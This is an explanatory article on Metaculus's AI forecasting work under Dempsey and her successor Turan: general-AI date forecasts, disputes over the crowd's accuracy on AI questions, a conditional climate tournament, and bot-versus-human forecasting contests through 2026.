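In her September 2022 announcement, Dempsey called navigating the future of "transformative AI" one of the most important challenges of the time, and wrote that AI development promises "both enormous risks and opportunities for society". AI became one of four focus areas for Metaculus, alongside biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change.

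She did not say which risks she meant. The announcement, her letter for 2022 and the FAS interview contain no probability of catastrophe, date for general AI or position on regulation. Her sentence about risks and opportunities is consistent with a fear of human extinction or with a concern mainly about jobs. Her decision to build a team shows that she thought the subject deserved resources, but there is no good basis for attributing a more detailed view to her.

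Metaculus promoted Lawrence Phillips from senior machine learning engineer to lead the team. He was preparing a plan for the next year and was to publish a detailed roadmap. Dempsey advertised three posts under him: a quantitative research analyst, an AI forecasting research analyst and a machine learning engineer.

Metaculus wrote in its recruitment notice that the team would learn more from the crowd of forecasters by writing revealing questions, running tournaments and coordinating Pro Forecasters. The team would also build its own quantitative models to forecast a large set of questions about AI and to test ideas about what drives progress in the field. It would keep the company's AI data current and share its findings with researchers and decision makers.

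The modeling continued an aim of the AI progress tournament, now with dedicated staff. The work was harder than the recruitment notice suggested, because most of the big questions about AI would have no outcome to score for years, so the team would have trouble showing that its models were more accurate than the crowd's forecasts.

### When the crowd expected general AI

The best-known Metaculus forecasts about AI are the predicted dates for two questions. The first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is about a system that can match an educated person on a set of tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists some of these tests, including solving the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system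 must have all the required skills and be able to explain what it does.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and has stricter criteria. The system must also pass a two-hour test in which a human questioner tries to expose it as a machine. It needs expertise in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated object from instructions.

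The median dates moved as follows. A dash means that no reading is available for that time.

| Time of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Around the end of 2024 | December 2026 | — |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
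| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| December 2026 | — | April 2030 |

During Dempsey's tenure, between about spring 2022 and spring 2023, the expected date of general AI became roughly 26 years earlier and that of weakly general AI almost 17 years earlier. According to The Decoder, advances in language models were probably the cause.

Some of the movement may have come from new forecasters. The weaker question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article. The Community Prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so on a question with n forecasters, roughly √n new forecasts can shift it noticeably, or about 27 for 747 forecasters. A burst of publicity could therefore bring the date forward even if no earlier forecaster changed their mind.

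Users also had little incentive to forecast carefully. Both questions can stay open until about 2200, so a user who entered a careless date in 2022 would probably not get a bad score for a long time.

Since 2023, Metaculus' forecast dates for general AI have moved in both directions. Around the end of 2024, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was in December 2026, and by July 2026 it was in September 2027. The spring 2023 median had been January 2026, which passed with the question still open. This was a mild miss, since a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. The forecast for the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, slipped to 2033 in late 2025, but in December 2026 it was April 15, 2030, within two weeks of its February 2025 date.

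An exact day gives a false impression of agreement. In February 2025, the middle half of the crowd's probability for when general AI would arrive ran from October 2026 to April 2038, more than 11 years. Dempsey ran the company that published the crowd's dates, but she did not endorse either one in her announcement, her letter or the FAS interview.

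## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over AI accuracy, the handover to Deger Turan and what followed

The questions about general AI may stay open for years, but by early 2023 dozens of narrower AI questions had resolved. In March, *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) pointed out that the crowd had done poorly on some of them. On binary questions in the site's "artificial intelligence" category, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237, hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Its score across all subjects was 0.126.

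### The "near chance" dispute

Metaculus staff objected to a claim that the AI forecasts were "near chance". They put those words in quotation marks, but were probably paraphrasing Grilo, who had written "close to random". The 0.237 figure came from Metaculus's own track-record page, while Grilo's separate estimate was 0.230. The same post noted that the Metaculus Prediction did much better in this category, at 0.168, and that other categories also contained AI questions.

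That April, Grilo reported in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (2023) that adding those categories improved the crowd's score to 0.210. By the end of July, Metaculus had published its own analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved.

| Questions | Measure | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Uninformed forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 binary, one AI category (March post) | Brier | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.25 |
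| 64 binary, all AI categories (April post) | Brier | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0.25 |
| 64 binary, all AI categories (staff reply) | Brier | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| 88 continuous, all AI categories (staff reply) | CRPS | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The category behind the 0.237 score held 46 of the 64 binary AI questions, or 72%, though the staff wrote that the score relied on "only a small subset" of the AI questions. For the average to improve as much as it did, the other 18 must have scored around 0.14, close to the site's usual standard. Much of the dispute is about whether those 18 questions belong in the sample.

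The staff's main argument was about calibration. If an event has probability p and a forecaster answers p, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 when p is 30% and 0.09 when p is 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore expect to score worse than 0.207 on any question with a probability between about 30% and 70%. In the staff's simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The staff concluded that nobody could call the crowd's accuracy near chance, because the data could not rule out perfect calibration.

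That doesn't follow, because someone who answers 50% to every coin flip is perfectly calibrated but does no better than chance. A useful forecaster also has to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and calibration alone does not show whether they can.

A better defense of the crowd is that its score of 0.207 was probably not luck. If all 64 questions were coin flips and the crowd knew nothing, a forecast that differed from 50% by d would have an expected score of 0.25 + d², so bolder guesses would make the expected score worse. If the questions were also independent, 0.207 would be more than three standard deviations better than expected, however bold the guesses. AI questions are not fully independent, since one breakthrough can settle several, but luck is still a poor explanation.

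Base rates don't explain the score either. A forecaster who somehow knew that 36.5% of the questions in the AI category would resolve yes could score 0.232 by giving that answer every time. To see what was possible without hindsight, Grilo tested a rule that used only related questions already resolved when each new one opened:

(1 + number resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved)

On AI questions this rule scored 0.248, clearly worse than the crowd.

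Still, beating chance does not require much accuracy, since a forecaster who put 54.5% on the right answer every time would also score 0.207. The crowd's early forecasts were worse. In figures Grilo posted under the March article, the Community Prediction in the AI category scored 0.254 a year before resolution, while the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107. With only 13 questions, this is weak evidence, but a planner would care more about those early forecasts than about ones made just before resolution.

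Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, who wrote the reply, all worked for Metaculus. A reader asked for the data and code, citing "an obvious conflict of interest". Metaculus answered that the data were available through the site's programming interface, and that the code was messy but the company could send it or tidy it up for publication.

An outside check would have been useful, because the figures for the Metaculus Prediction don't match. Grilo reported 0.160 and the staff reported 0.182, apparently for the same 64 questions. Grilo's table also lists 0.182, but for forecasts made a tenth of the way through each question's life. That may be a coincidence, or the staff may have used the early figure by mistake. Grilo's 0.210 for the Community Prediction came from Metaculus's track-record page, so it isn't an independent check.

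### Results of the AI progress tournament

On the continuous questions, the Community Prediction's error was 44% below that of a flat curve, compared with 17% below that of an uninformed forecast on the binary questions. The continuous result looks like the strongest part of Metaculus's reply, but a flat curve can be very easy to beat. For example, nobody who looks up the current weight of technology companies in the S&P 500 would think every value in a wide range equally likely next year.

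In July 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the AI progress tournament, published Prieto's analysis of the results, which were less flattering. By June, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed. It averaged a log score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. A forecaster who correctly ruled out half of the range every time would average about 0.7, while averaging 2.17 would require ruling out nearly nine-tenths. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat curve.

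Metaculus had described its AI forecasts as "robustly" better than naive baselines, while Prieto wrote that the tournament forecasts "narrowly" beat chance. Both descriptions are reasonable, and they differ mainly in the score used. They probably cover many of the same forecasts, because the staff's 88 questions included the tournament's.

CRPS gives credit for being close, whereas the log score depends only on the probability given to the exact answer. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the answer lies between 45% and 55% of the way along the range, but it is at 60%. The CRPS is about 0.083, slightly better than the 0.093 for a flat curve. The log score is about −4.6, close to the worst Metaculus allows, against 0 for the flat curve. The two studies are therefore consistent if the crowd was often roughly right but too sure of itself. A Metaculus staff member gave much the same explanation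 in the discussion of the reply, saying that the crowd was overconfident on its worst continuous AI questions and that extremising made this worse.

Prieto also looked for bias by checking where each true value fell within the crowd's distribution. An unbiased crowd should see the answers spread evenly from bottom to top. Taken together, they were. The separate topics gave a different picture:

- AI systems improved on benchmarks faster than the crowd expected.
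- Computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly than it expected.
- Economic indicators also came in slightly low, but chance could explain that.

Errors in opposite directions had offset one another in the total, which hid them. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often badly wrong. The answer was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the crowd's forecast distribution than anywhere in the next four-tenths.

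The benchmark result is the most worrying for anyone using the forecasts to prepare for AI, because those questions measured most directly what AI systems could do. Most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so forecasters may have since learned from the surprise.

Prieto found no sign that forecasts were worse when questions took longer to resolve after closing. This is mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting, although the sample left out 42 questions, some of which ran for more than six years.

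Questions with more forecasters did not have better scores. The number of forecasters ranged from 25 to 100, and Prieto suggested that 25 may be enough to get nearly all the benefit of a crowd. An earlier AI series on Metaculus, with top forecasters and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.766. Choosing forecasters well may have helped more than adding them, though the earlier series had only 11 resolved continuous questions, and they were different ones.

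### Shared errors and the climate tournament

These results bear on Dempsey's claim to FAS, before the Climate Tipping Points Tournament, that forecasters' errors cancel out. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 forecasts instead of 25 would halve the typical error, but Prieto found no gain from larger crowds. Popular questions may differ from others in difficulty, which could hide a gain, but the crowd's underestimate of benchmark progress also suggests that forecasters shared mistakes.

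Dempsey also told FAS that Metaculus corrected for cognitive biases by giving more weight to forecasters with good records. The Metaculus Prediction, which used such weights, was much more accurate than the Community Prediction on binary AI questions but slightly less accurate on continuous ones. It also pushed probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, so it is unclear from the scores how much the weights contributed.

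Her third claim was that the system was designed to get more accurate over time. Grilo found a slight tendency for newer questions across the site to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.14. Newer AI questions tended to have worse scores, with a correlation of 0.18, but with 33 questions this is indistinguishable from no trend.

The climate tournament applied these methods to a harder problem. Researchers at the University of Exeter had identified "positive tipping points", where a modest change could set off a self-reinforcing shift away from fossil fuels. FAS contributed policy knowledge, and Metaculus users were to forecast which policies might trigger such a shift. Questions covered subjects such as zero-emission vehicle adoption and charging network growth, with and without a given policy.

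Dempsey wanted the questions to stay close to decisions that officials might realistically make. She told FAS that Metaculus could estimate how emissions would change if a government banned all cars tomorrow, but that the answer wouldn't be very useful. Anyone curious enough could take part, and she recommended building a simple model or applying Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

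If a policy passes, Metaculus can score the conditional forecasts that assumed it would, but not those that assumed it wouldn't, because no one can observe what would have happened without the policy. Metaculus can therefore never score the difference between the two forecasts, which is the number an official wants.

Subtraction does help when users overestimate electric car sales by the same amount in both cases, because the error disappears from the difference. Here Dempsey's idea of errors canceling out works even when everyone shares them. But a shared mistake about the policy's effect remains in full, and no later score will reveal it. Metaculus nevertheless continued with the method and launched a contest called the Conditional Cup in late 2023.

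### The last AI tournaments and the handover

In March 2024, Dempsey's last full month as chief executive, Metaculus was promoting two sets of AI questions. The Future of AI series drew on uncertainties identified by Arb Research, a research consultancy. One question was whether the world would get an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. AI Benchmarks, a collaboration with a student AI safety group at Harvard, covered how leading models would perform on difficult tests in 2025 and whether AI agents would be able to copy themselves and adapt without human help. These questions were more closely related to the risks of AI than the 2020 tournament's questions about paper counts were.

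On April 18, 2024, Metaculus announced that Deger Turan would succeed Dempsey, who had been chief executive for about three years and ten months. She stayed on as a board member and adviser. FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan* also gives 2024 as the year he joined as chief executive, so the sources that end her tenure in 2023 are wrong.

Before joining Metaculus, Turan was the first president and chief executive of the AI Objectives Institute, according to Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan*. There he developed Talk to the City, a platform meant to improve communication between under-resourced communities and the officials who serve them. He had earlier founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand for governments, hedge funds and retailers.

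One of his first public decisions was to make the platform's code open source. Metaculus announced on June 5 that it would do so in the third quarter of 2024. Turan wanted outside programmers to propose changes and users to influence what the company built. He argued that a platform that depends on its forecasters' trust needs their participation.

Some of the people who had worked on AI under Dempsey, including Mühlbacher and Lawrence Phillips, moved to FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Metaculus had promoted Phillips in 2022 to lead its AI forecasting team. Bosse, Mühlbacher, Phillips and colleagues (2026) list FutureSearch as their employer in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. It is unclear whether Mühlbacher and Phillips left Metaculus before or after the handover.

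In their paper, Bosse and colleagues automate work that Metaculus does largely by hand. AI agents wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them the following January. An expert checked a random 100 and found that three should have been annulled and four had been resolved incorrectly. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus. With a sample of 100, the plausible range is about 1% to 8%, so their rate is likely but not certain to be lower.

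### Bots against Pro Forecasters

Under Turan, Metaculus began to test whether AI systems could replace its human forecasters. Since the third quarter of 2024, it has run contests in which outside developers enter bots and a team of Pro Forecasters answers some of the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) lists a prize pool of $50,000 a season, as much as the whole AI progress tournament offered.

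In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus compared ten Pros with the ten best bots on 99 questions. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so that a lucky run in the comparison could not get a bot onto the team. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' answers. For a binary question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is

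100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros won. A score of −20 means the probability the bots gave the actual outcome was about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it.

| Round | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
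| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The Pros still led, but by far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The four best individual forecasters were still human, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

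The ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, but all 274 together did worse, scoring −12.08. Weak forecasters can make a median less accurate, and bots that use the same few models and news searches are likely to share mistakes.

Other contests also put AI level with the best human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between leading models and elite human forecasters was closing on its benchmark. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on August 20 a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and bots, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, which makes such bots, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

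By November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on traditional questions. The first remaining challenge he listed was whether they could make good conditional forecasts, the kind Dempsey had wanted for climate policy.
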